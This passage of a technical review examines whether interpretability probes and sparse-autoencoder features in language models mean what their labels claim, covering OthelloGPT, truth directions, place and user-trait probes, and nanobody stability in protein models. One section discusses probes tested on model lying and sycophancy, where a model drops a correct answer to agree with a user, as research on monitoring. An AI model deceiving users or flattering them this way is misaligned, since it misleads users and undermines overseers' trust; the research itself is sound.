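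*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites an example of such a rule from earlier work. A neuron in layer 1 responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours", because the player who has just moved is now the opponent. This is a good guess, since the move may well have trapped the discs on B4 and C4 between A4 and D4. But the rule doesn't check the colours of those discs, and the move to A4 could have been legal because of discs in another direction. Other neurons would then have to correct the mistake.

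To look for rules systematically, Singh and colleagues trained a decision tree for each neuron. The tree predicts how active the neuron will be from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions, such as whether E2 is mine or whether the last move flipped D1. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The model still predicted legal moves accurately when the team replaced such neurons with their trees' predictions, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the neurons.

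They also tested whether individual rules correctly describe what the neurons do. For each playable square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They then switched off the neurons whose trees matched the first pattern. If the rules are right, the model should stop predicting the move when only the first pattern makes it legal, but keep predicting it when only the second does. Excluding the squares around the centre, the move's probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with the first pattern and 8% of positions with the second.

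The neurons are therefore fairly specific to their patterns, but without them the model still gave the move at least a tenth of its original probability in about two-thirds of positions. Singh and colleagues conclude that their account is missing other mechanisms. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 did not fit a short tree, and the team cites other work that found circuits that pass on flips across many moves, which local rules don't describe.

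These rules are consistent with a board representation. The neurons that the trees fit best were mostly in layers 5 and 6, after the model has worked out most of the board, and their rules are about who owns which squares. Singh and colleagues got similar results when they gave the trees the probes' readings of the internal state instead of the true board. So one set of rules may produce the board and another may use it to find legal moves. The disagreement is about whether a general procedure exists alongside the rules that produce the board, and good probe scores and successful edits are compatible with either answer.

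Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tried to avoid probes altogether, because a probe may pick up spurious correlations and says little about how the information is organised. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. With all the random games, every one of them made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. The team then tested whether different models had arrived at similar representations. For the internal states *F*₁ and *F*₂ of two models on the same games, they looked for the matrix *W* that minimises

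‖*WF*₁ − *F*₂‖

After this conversion, the average cosine similarity between two models' states ranged from 0.69 to 0.97. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence that the models represent the board than the earlier probes provided.

It is weaker evidence on that point. The states came from each model's final layer, which produces the predictions, so models that predict similar moves may have similar states there whether or not they represent a board. The comparison also used models trained on only 20,000 games. When those games were random, 24% to 38% of the models' moves were illegal, so the models could hardly all have represented the board accurately and used that representation well. The similarity shows that different networks learn something in common from Othello, but without probes or edits we can't tell what it is.

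Even the better evidence comes mainly from a model trained on random games, which has to track the board because its only task is to find every legal move. Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 140,000 games between strong players, and even their nonlinear probe was wrong on at least 9.4% of squares in that model. The smaller amount of data may explain this, since 5.17% of the model's top moves were illegal. Or a model that only has to predict good moves may be able to ignore parts of the board that rarely affect them.

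## Truth, places and user traits in language models

Most concepts that researchers look for in language models can't be checked against an exact record, as the Othello board allows. To train a probe for truth, somebody has to decide which statements are true, and the probe may learn to predict those labels from the wording of the statements. Probes for the location of a city or the age of a user have the same weakness. Researchers have studied truth a great deal because a reliable signal for it could reveal when a model writes something it internally represents as false.

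### A search without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth without telling the probe which statements were true. They relied instead on the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". The model's internal states for the two texts differ partly because the last word differs, so the team subtracts the average "Yes" state from the state for each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts.

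A linear probe then converts each state into a probability that the text is true, *p*₊ for the "Yes" text and *p*₋ for the "No" text. Training minimises the average over all questions of

(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term requires one probability to be close to zero.

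Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted so that half were "yes", were correct 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The training doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored CCS with whichever choice gave the higher accuracy. They also showed the models questions with wrong answers as examples. This badly misled only one model, whose own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while CCS stayed above 82%.

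The argument for calling this direction "truth" depended on the claim that few other features in a language model would meet the same logical requirement.

### Banana or shed

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. One of their examples uses film reviews, with two texts for each review, one calling it "positive" and the other "negative". They added "Banana" to both texts for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" to both texts for the other half.

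A probe that detects only which word was added to the review can reach a loss of zero, the lowest possible. For a "Shed" review it gives *p*₊ = 1 and *p*₋ = 0, so the first term of the loss is (1 − 1)² = 0 and the second is 0² = 0. For a "Banana" review it gives *p*₊ = 0 and *p*₋ = 1, and both terms are again zero. A good but slightly uncertain probe for the review's sentiment might give 0.9 and 0.2, for a loss of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, so it scores worse on the training loss than the probe for the added word.

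A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing each *p* with 1 − *p* for both texts of those questions flips all the probe's answers to them. The loss stays the same, provided it is slightly corrected to treat 0 and 1 alike.

The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. The "Shed" probe has to give a high value to "positive" with "Shed" and "negative" with "Banana", and a low value to the other two combinations. A linear probe can't compute that from separate signals for the two words, for the same reason that it couldn't convert ownership into colour in Othello. It could only work if the model's state already contained the combination.

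In the experiments on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, the extra words lowered accuracy on the reviews to 50% for CCS and for two standard methods of finding the main division in a set of data. The two standard methods identified the added word accurately, and so did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights.

Adding "Banana" to the data is artificial, so the team also tried a more natural distraction, the sentence "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. In a third experiment, the text explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's answers on companies and the correct answers on everything else, while the other two methods were mostly unaffected.

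The label "Alice's opinion" may itself be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe could instead detect whether the two sentiment words in the text, each either "positive" or "negative", are the same.

These results refute the argument from logic, but they don't show that the models lack a representation of truth. A probe trained with labels did well in all the experiments, so the relevant information was still there. The methods were also harder to mislead on a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, where Alice had to repeat the opinion several times before they picked it up. The attempt to identify truth by its consistency failed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the hidden assumption that knowledge will be the most prominent difference left between the two texts once the subtraction has removed the first, but some other difference may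 be more prominent.

### Labelled statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, returned to labeled data, using simple statements that are clearly true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". Each dataset had one topic and one sentence pattern: cities, Spanish words and their English meanings, or comparisons of two numbers. They used models from Meta's Llama 2 family and calculated the probe's direction as the average state for true statements minus the average state for false ones.

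The most obvious alternative explanation was that the truth probes detected plausibility, since a language model predicts text and "Paris is in France" is more probable than "Paris is in Vietnam". On the Spanish translations, truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the log probability that the largest model gave the statement. Inserting "not" changed the correlation to −0.89, because the model still gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did well on the Spanish translations but worse than guessing on some other datasets, so plausibility could not account for the truth probes' results.

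To test whether the models used the direction, researchers added it to the model's state for a false translation and asked the model whether the statement was true. A score of 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident as it is about true statements. In the model with 13 billion weights, the direction learned from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 when added to false statements and 0.97 when subtracted from true ones. But the direction learned from likely and unlikely text also scored 0.70 and 0.54. The edited statements were the Spanish translations, where truth and plausibility nearly coincide, so a successful edit is weak evidence about which of the two the direction represents.

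### What the wording gives away

Garg measured how well the wording alone predicts truth in these datasets, using simple classifiers given only short runs of words and letters. On most datasets they scored close to 0.50, about what guessing would score. On the number comparisons they scored 0.99 for "larger than" and 0.97 for "smaller than". In "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", the words "than fifty" show roughly how big the second number is, and a classifier can learn how strongly each such phrase predicts that the statement is true or false. A probe that scores 0.99 on new number comparisons after training on others therefore provides almost no evidence that the model represents truth.

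Testing the probe on a different dataset changes the result. Garg trained the wording classifiers on one dataset, tested them on another, and compared them with the probes Marks and Tegmark published for two model sizes.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than, smaller than | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, negated cities | Negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
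| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

A probe can't use the fact that "than fifty" favours "true" to decide whether "nariz" means "giraffe". To succeed on both number comparisons and translations, it has to use something they share, and the less alike the datasets are, the fewer shared features it could be using. In the first row, the probes recover 94% of the possible improvement over wording alone. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also requires a valid truth probe to work on other phrasings and subjects, because high accuracy on unseen statements of the same kind cannot rule out a proxy for truth.

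Plausibility could still explain the first row, because plausible Spanish translations are nearly always true. It can't explain the second row, because a probe for plausibility should be wrong on most negated translations, and the truth probes were right on at least 96% of them.

The last two rows show failures. A classifier trained on "larger than" scored 0.00 on "smaller than" because what it had learned gives exactly the wrong answer there, and the smaller model's probe did hardly better. The largest model's probe for cities was right on only 37% of negated statements about cities. It may have learned something like "these two names belong together", which matches truth only in statements without "not". Training on statements together with their opposites removes that shortcut. These failures are also a reason to choose test data for which the rival explanation predicts the opposite result,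 because data that is merely different may not rule it out.

Whether a label fits can also depend on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They measured AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. From layer 4 on, it was almost perfect for new statements of this kind. For negated statements, it was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means the probes ranked them almost exactly backwards. The probes worked for both kinds only in the middle layers. "Truth" would therefore be a reasonable label for the later direction but not for the early one, even though their scores on the original kind of statement hardly differ. Even the later direction was reliable mainly where the model could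 recall the facts, and much less so where it had to count or calculate, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five.

### Truth, common belief or what the model will say

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from what most people believe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements generalise well in capable models, and says that these probes probably capture the overlap between truth and common belief. A direction could also track what the model is about to output, or what someone expects it to output.

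The best evidence that a truth probe does not simply read what the model is prepared to say comes from role-play. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. The model gave answers that fitted the figure's identity 98% of the time. They then used a probe to score falsehoods the figure would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. The scores of these falsehoods rose by only 0.05, but should have risen much more if the probe read what the model was prepared to say. Larger rises were possible, since false statements about historical evils rose by 0.28 in a version of the model that fine-tuning had made broadly harmful.

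Two details complicate this. First, the falsehoods that the figures would have believed scored 0.43 after the training, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it, which was already well above the average for falsehoods. The probe may be responding partly to the fact that many people once wrote such things, though any unfamiliar subject might produce a middling score. Second, role-play lowered the scores of these falsehoods less than it lowered the scores of other falsehoods on the same topics. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that the probe may track coherence or how likely a statement is to appear.

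Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest opposing evidence in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, which supports a broad notion of truth. They then tested the probes on two kinds of lying. In one, the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. This made false statements the expected ones, so the team labelled true statements as lies. The AUROC fell to about 0.55 on both kinds, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

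In the second test, a probe for literal truth should have scored close to 0, because the labels were reversed, and a probe for meeting expectations should have scored close to 1. The score of 0.55 fits neither. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them, and the team concluded that the narrower training had missed a general direction. But because the training data included the reversed labels, that direction can't be literal truth either and is closer to "honest in this context".

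In a smaller Llama model, adding a general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while adding most of the narrower directions slightly increased it. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not for controlling it.

*Not One Belief* (2026) provides other evidence that probes can follow the model's answer instead of the fact. During a conversation, a fixed truth probe on Qwen2.5-7B moved with whichever answer the model kept. This model is much smaller than the one in the role-play study, and the two results could differ because of model size or because of the task. A model that has settled on an answer under questioning may really have changed its estimate, whereas one that plays Darwin need not have.

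Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) make a different objection in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, that the separation between true and false depends on familiar wording. They added typos to statements, changed the word order or translated them, then trained new probes on the altered text. On simple statements, the AUROC started at 0.96 or more and fell steadily as the text became less like ordinary training data. It fell even for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. The decline can't come from an old probe failing to transfer, because the probes were retrained. This limits where a truth probe can be trusted, but it doesn't show that the probe measures familiarity, because a model that has trouble reading a garbled sentence will also represent its truth poorly.

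The evidence supports a narrow claim that the middle layers of capable models contain a direction that separates true from false short factual statements, and that neither wording nor plausibility explains this separation. The tests on lying do not justify calling the direction "what the model believes", and how it relates to common belief remains an open question.

### Where places are

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of places from Llama 2's internal state at the end of each name, and the dates of people, works and headlines in the same way. The names contain clues, such as "Iowa" in "Iowa's Dallas County". Garg's baseline used only sequences of two to four letters. The scores are *R*² values.

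| Target | Spelling alone | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, world | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location, United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location, New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Date, historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Date, entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Date, news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

For the world as a whole, spelling accounts for about two-thirds of the probes' score, but the probes still close 70% to 77% of the gap between the score from spelling alone and a perfect score. The models therefore have information about where places are that can't be learned from the spelling of the training names.

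In New York, by contrast, the smaller model's probe scored below the floor, and the larger model's score of 0.36 is within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37). Place names there often include a borough or a number, and the probes may use only those clues. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the largest model did best and suggested that larger models may form maps of individual cities, but the larger model may just be better at using the same clues. When Gurnee and Tegmark left whole boroughs out of the training, their probes did only slightly better than chance on those boroughs.

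The floor for entertainment is low, possibly because the original split kept all of each creator's works on the same side. Clues learned from one creator's titles then don't help with another's, much as phrases about numbers don't help with Spanish.

### Who is typing

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from conversations with Llama-2-Chat. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. This suggests that the model builds up a picture of its user, but the evidence comes from simulated conversations in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself played people with assigned traits.

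Garg's wording classifiers, which use no language model, scored between 0.92 and 0.98 on the same conversations. For each trait, the probe's score was within the classifier's margin of error.

| Trait | Wording alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The probes the team used to steer the model's replies, a second set, all scored slightly below the classifiers that used the conversation's wording. Those classifiers did equally well when they saw only the user's side of the conversation, so the clues were in what the imaginary users wrote.

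This result neither establishes nor rules out an internal representation of the user. A model would score about 0.97 on these conversations whether it had a detailed picture of its user or merely passed on the words. The share of headroom that a probe recovers is also meaningless when the headroom is this small. On education, for example, a score one point below the floor works out at −24%.

Garg suggests using conversations whose wording does not cue the trait. They would still have to contain some evidence of it, since the text is the model's only input. A more modest test would train the probes on GPT-3.5's conversations and run them on Llama-2-Chat's. When Garg did this with the wording classifiers, they scored only 0.76 on gender, 0.88 on age and 0.90 on socioeconomic status, partly because they had learned GPT-3.5's style along with the traits, so a probe could score higher.

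## Stability in protein models

A laboratory can change one part of a protein, leave the rest alone and measure how its stability changes. This makes stability easier to test than a user's age, because it is hard to write a conversation that gives evidence of age without the wording that usually goes with it. A feature that tracks stability should rise and fall with the measurements, while one that tracks something else common among stable proteins should change only when that other property does.

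A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. Most proteins work only when the chain has folded into a particular shape, and a stable protein strongly favours that shape over the loose chain. Biochemists express this as the folding energy ΔG, the energy of the folded state minus that of the unfolded state, so a stable protein has a negative ΔG. For every unfolded molecule there are

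exp(−ΔG / *RT*)

folded ones, where *T* is the temperature and *R* is a constant. At room temperature, a ΔG of −1.4 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) means about ten folded molecules for each unfolded one. A mutation, which replaces one amino acid with another, changes the folding energy by

ΔΔG = ΔG(mutant) − ΔG(original)

A positive ΔΔG means that the mutation makes the protein less stable.

Laboratories often measure a protein's melting temperature instead of its folding energy. *NbThermo* (Valdés-Tresanco, Valdés-Tresanco and colleagues, 2023) defines melting temperature as the temperature at which about half of the protein's molecules are unfolded. The two measures usually rank two similar proteins in the same order of stability, but a protein can melt at a higher temperature than another and still have a weaker folding energy at room temperature.

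### The nanobody study

Nanobodies are small antibody fragments from camels, llamas and their relatives, and drug developers want ones that withstand heat. Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026), in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, asked what a model learns when it is trained to predict nanobodies' melting temperatures. They fine-tuned the smallest version of ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. The temperatures came from a benchmark in *NbBench* (Zhang and Tsuda, 2025), which pooled three collections of "experimentally measured or computationally inferred" values. They used 522 nanobodies for training, 95 for choosing settings (Zhang and Tsuda list 92) and 147 for testing.

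ESM-2 represents each amino acid in a sequence as 320 numbers. Murakami and colleagues averaged these over the sequence and fitted a weighted sum of the averages to predict a nanobody's melting temperature. With ESM-2 unchanged, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.695 with the recorded temperatures of the test nanobodies. When they also fine-tuned ESM-2, adjusting its own weights, the correlation rose to 0.780 (95% interval 0.689 to 0.849) and the average error fell from 6.1 to 5.0 °C. Larger versions of ESM-2 did no better.

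Zhang and Tsuda had reached only 0.389 with an unchanged ESM-2 almost 20 times larger. They read a single summary position instead of averaging over the sequence, and used a small network instead of a weighted sum. How the model was read therefore seems to have mattered more than the fine-tuning. An average over the sequence can easily preserve how much of each amino acid a protein contains, so this is a first hint that amino acid counts may explain much of the result.

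The team then trained an SAE with 10,240 features on the fine-tuned model's last layer, using 100,000 other nanobody sequences. They averaged each feature over a sequence and fitted a new weighted sum of these averages to the melting temperatures. On the test set, the sum had a correlation of 0.787 with melting temperature. The team treated features with large positive weights as candidates for stabilising patterns, and those with large negative weights as candidates for destabilising ones. They named the features by looking at which amino acids activated each one and where those amino acids lie in the folded protein.

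| Feature | Rank of its weight | Strongest on | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6643 | 1st positive | Glutamic acid at position 51 | Known: characteristic of nanobodies |
| 8331 | 4th positive | Tyrosine at 104 | Proposed: packs the base of a binding loop |
| 6399 | 8th positive | Cysteine at 23 | Known: half of a disulfide bond |
| 5814 | 9th positive | Phenylalanine at 44 | Known: characteristic of nanobodies |
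| 7925 | 10th positive | Methionine at 41 | Proposed: fills a pocket in the core |
| 4597 | 1st negative | Exposed amino acids on the framework | Proposed: surface repels water too much |
| 2139 | 6th negative | Lysine at 87 | Proposed: unfavourable charge |

A disulfide bond joins two cysteines and so fastens two parts of the chain together. Positions 44 and 51 are two of four positions that help nanobodies stay folded without the partner chain that ordinary antibodies have. Several of the other features with large weights were hard to interpret. The ranking is also uncertain, because 522 training sequences can't determine 10,240 weights, and another way of fitting them could favour other features.

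In the fine-tuned model, the strongest positive and negative features correlated well with melting temperature. The corresponding features of the unchanged model showed no clear correlation, and Murakami and colleagues suggest that this model had no concepts specific to melting temperature. But its SAE features together reached a correlation of 0.739, so it did contain the information, spread over many features. Fine-tuning rewards a model for arranging its internal state by melting temperature, and would do so even if the model relied entirely on surface patterns.

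Finding known stabilisers shows that the features mark positions that matter, but not that they distinguish stable nanobodies from unstable ones, since nearly every nanobody has the cysteine at position 23. Valdés-Tresanco and colleagues compared the framework, the part outside the binding loops, in nanobodies that melt at 60 °C or below and at 75 °C or above. The typical sequences of the two groups differed at only four positions for llamas and two for camels, and the differing amino acids occurred in both groups. Four of the five positive features in the table mark framework positions, so these four may indicate what makes a protein a nanobody more than what makes it stable.

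### Nine simulated mutations

Murakami and colleagues tested their interpretations with free energy perturbation, a simulation that gradually turns one amino acid into another and estimates the ΔΔG. They compared this estimate with the change in melting temperature predicted from the SAE features.

| Nanobody | Position | Mutation | Simulated ΔΔG (kcal/mol) | Predicted change (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
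| A | 102 | Alanine to tyrosine | +2.11 | −0.75 |
| A | 103 | Valine to tyrosine | +0.13 | −0.22 |
| A | 104 | Phenylalanine to tyrosine | −1.65 | +0.58 |
| B | 40 | Histidine to methionine | −7.69 | +0.80 |
| B | 41 | Histidine to methionine | −8.89 | +1.11 |
| B | 42 | Glycine to methionine | −2.66 | +2.07 |
| C | 141 | Glutamine to glycine | +0.66 | −2.18 |
| C | 22 | Serine to alanine | −0.46 | −1.69 |
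| C | 23 | Cysteine to alanine | +1.40 | −17.57 |

The direction agrees in eight of the nine cases. The tyrosine mutations are the most informative. Each adds one tyrosine, but only the one at position 104 is stabilising, which a feature that merely counted tyrosines could not predict. The methionine mutations are less convincing, because all three are stabilising in the simulation and the largest predicted gain is at position 42 rather than at 41, where the feature is supposed to matter.

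The sizes of the changes don't match well. By the formula above, a ΔΔG of −8.89 multiplies the ratio of folded to unfolded molecules by about three million, but the predicted gain is only 1.11 °C. Losing the cysteine reduces the ratio only about tenfold, but the predicted loss is 17.57 °C. The predictions also combine all the features, so the agreement does not show that feature 8331 or 7925 was responsible.

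Nobody made these nine mutants for the study or measured their stability. The study's laboratory data are the melting temperatures used for training. The feature names depend on expert interpretation, as the team acknowledges. The stabilising roles of tyrosine 104 and methionine 41 are hypotheses with some support from simulation.

### Features compared with measured folding energies

Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, compared SAE features with laboratory measurements of how single mutations affect the folding energy of protein domains (parts of proteins that fold on their own). They used 412 of the many domains that a single laboratory had measured. Their SAE, MotifAE, has 40,960 features and was trained on the last layer of a larger ESM-2. Its training includes an extra term that encourages a feature to respond similarly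 to nearby amino acids, because functional parts of a protein often span several neighbours.

ESM-2 gives every amino acid a probability at every position, so it can score a mutation by

log *p*(new amino acid) − log *p*(original amino acid)

A low score means that the mutation is unlike what evolution has kept. Such mutations are often destabilising, but evolution also keeps amino acids for other reasons, such as binding to another molecule. To isolate stability, the team gave each feature an on-off switch and rebuilt ESM-2's internal state from the features that were on. They adjusted the switches until ranking the mutations by score matched ranking them by measured effect as closely as possible, which left 1,404 features on.

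They chose the features on 285 domains and tested them on 127 others whose sequences were less than 30% identical to those. On both sets, the median rank correlation within a domain was 0.43 for ESM-2 and 0.61 with the selected features. This is much better evidence than a correlation across different nanobodies, because every comparison is between mutations of the same domain, measured in the same laboratory, and the improvement carried over to unrelated domains.

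The result supports the label "stability" for the 1,404 features as a group, but not for any one of them. Feature f8824 had a median correlation of 0.36, across 177 experiments, with how much mutations at each position mattered. But these experiments measured growth, binding and enzyme activity as well as stability, so "important position" would be a better label for f8824. Hou and colleagues also note that ordinary conservation scores, which measure how little a position varies in evolution, match or outperform the best single feature.

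### What else could explain the correlation?

Stable proteins may belong to particular families. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, found many ESM-2 features that respond strongly to only one protein family, such as one for the central helix of beta-lactamases. If a dataset contains a family of unusually stable proteins, a feature that responds to that family will predict stability. The same problem can arise with nanobodies, even though they all belong to one broad family, because a dataset can contain many variants of a single nanobody.

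Amino-acid composition is another explanation, and Adams and colleagues have direct evidence for it. They trained probes on SAE features to predict the melting temperatures of proteins from 13 species, and the probes relied mostly on simple amino-acid statistics. In one layer, the features with the largest positive weights activated on arginine, tyrosine and leucine, and those with the largest negative weights activated on glutamine, aspartic acid and threonine.

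*Prediction of protein biophysical traits from limited data* (Ramon, Ni and colleagues, 2025) provides an approximate baseline for nanobodies. A predictor given only the amino acid at each position, with no language model, reached a rank correlation of 0.784 on the paper's 640 nanobodies, about the same as the fine-tuned model's 0.780. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Ramon and colleagues spread similar sequences across their training and test sets, which makes the task easier. Running the same simple predictor on Murakami and colleagues' split would show how much the language model adds.

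The features that Hou and colleagues selected were most active on amino acids buried inside the protein. This is expected if they track stability, since the core holds a protein together, but features that detected only burial would show the same pattern. Hou and colleagues do not report a stricter test that compares equally buried positions and checks whether the features still predict which of them tolerate mutations.

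The temperature data may contain patterns that come from how they were collected. Ramon and colleagues found that repeated measurements of the same nanobody differed by an average of 2.4 °C. They also found that all the values of 42 °C or below came from a single study of destabilising mutations, so a feature that recognised the nanobodies in that study could predict the lowest temperatures without tracking stability. The measuring technique is less of a concern. Valdés-Tresanco and colleagues report medians between 67 and 69 °C for the three most common techniques, and adding the technique as an input to the predictor did not significantly improve its predictions.

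### Crossing stability with a marker

A feature can correlate with stability without tracking it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 80 of 100 stable nanobodies and 20 of 100 unstable ones have a marker, such as a particular amino acid at one position. The table gives a feature's average activation in each group.

| Invented example | Marker present | Marker absent |
|---|---|---|
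| Stable | 9 (80 nanobodies) | 1 (20 nanobodies) |
| Unstable | 9 (20 nanobodies) | 1 (80 nanobodies) |

The feature averages 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4 in stable nanobodies and 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 in unstable ones. If the feature is always 9 when the marker is present and 1 when it is absent, its correlation with stability is 0.6. Calling a nanobody stable whenever the feature is high would be right 80% of the time. It would be right about as often on new nanobodies from the same source, so held-out validation would not reveal the problem.

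The feature tracks the marker rather than stability. It averages 9 among nanobodies with the marker and 1 among those without it, whether or not they are stable. If it tracked stability, it would be high in stable nanobodies and low in unstable ones, with or without the marker. Only the 40 nanobodies that are unstable with the marker or stable without it can separate the two explanations, so a test set needs enough of them.

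The marker may even help stabilize the protein, as a disulfide bond does. "Stability" would still be the wrong label, because the feature would also be highly active in a nanobody that has the bond but is unstable for some other reason.

### Mutations, families and measurements

Pairs of proteins that differ by a single mutation can provide combinations of marker and stability that are rare in nature. The two proteins belong to the same family, and their composition differs by only one amino acid. To separate a feature from its marker, researchers need some mutations that add the marker without stabilising the protein and others that stabilise it without adding the marker. Hou and colleagues used a large set of measured mutations but did not sort them this way. Murakami and colleagues used nine simulated mutations. They may have been able to do more without a laboratory, because the collections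 behind their data include many mutants with measured melting temperatures. They could have checked whether a feature changes with the measured melting temperature.

A simple rule may predict stability changes well, even for mutations whose effects have been measured. Replacing a water-repelling amino acid in a protein's core usually destabilises the protein, so a baseline for this test should include the original amino acid, its replacement and how deeply the position is buried.

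Testing on protein families that are absent from the training data guards against features that only recognise relatives of the training proteins. Hou and colleagues did this, and Adams and colleagues grouped their proteins at 25% sequence identity. Nanobodies are too similar to separate this strictly; those in Ramon and colleagues' data were 64% identical on average. Zhang and Tsuda grouped sequences at 70% identity, but some test sequences were still more than 80% identical to a training sequence. Murakami and colleagues found that 20 important features had similar activation profiles in the more and less familiar parts of the test set, with an average correlation of 0.81. This shows that the features respond to similar positions in less familiar nanobodies, but it doesn't show that they predict the stability of those nanobodies. A better test would leave every variant of one nanobody,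 or every measurement from one study, out of the training data.

In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) used a simpler safeguard for features that mark parts of a protein. They took the comparison amino acids from the same proteins as the positive examples, so a feature could not score well just by telling proteins apart. This doesn't work for melting temperature, which is a single value for the whole protein.

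The most direct test is to strengthen a feature inside the model, make the proteins the model then proposes, and measure their stability. Hou and colleagues did the first step. When they gave their selected features more weight, the designs had more water-repelling amino acids in the core, and more of them had improved predicted stability. They predicted stability with FoldX, a program that estimates folding energy from a protein's structure. Ramon and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.033) between FoldX scores and melting temperature across 46 different nanobodies. They still consider FoldX useful for mutations of one protein, which is closer to how Hou and colleagues used it.

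A computed score can also be named after a physical property. Hinjos and Urcelay steered a model towards higher and lower "instability", but their instability index is a formula applied to the amino-acid sequence. Steering moved the index in the intended direction, but repeatedly rewriting the proteins left them with mediocre predicted folding.

The feature that best detects a concept also may not make the model generate it. In another of their experiments, one feature identified zinc fingers (small structures that hold a zinc atom) better than any other, but the model never generated a zinc finger when they fixed that feature at a high value. Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, similarly found that features closely correlated with a concept did not reliably control what the model generated.

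Ramon and colleagues tested predictions in the laboratory. They chose six natural nanobodies at least 30% different from any in their data, three with high predicted melting temperatures and three with low ones. Cells produced all three with high predictions, and their measured melting temperatures were within 1.7 °C of the predicted ones. Cells produced none of the other three, which is consistent with low stability but meant that their melting temperatures could not be measured. The experiment tested a predictor rather than a feature, and testing a feature in the same way would also require control designs. These would be chosen without the feature but have as many new water-repelling amino acids in the core, to show whether the designs chosen with the feature were more stable.

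## Protein and genome features checked against databases

Measuring what a mutation does takes a laboratory, but much of what biologists know about proteins is already in databases. Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of UniProt, marks which stretch of a protein binds zinc, which amino acids carry out its chemical reaction and which regions belong to a known type of domain. If a feature is active exactly where Swiss-Prot records a zinc finger, "zinc finger" is probably a good label, and the concept is not new. If it is active where Swiss-Prot records nothing, the feature may be wrong, the database may lack an entry for a familiar concept, or the concept may be new.

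### From activations to an F1 score

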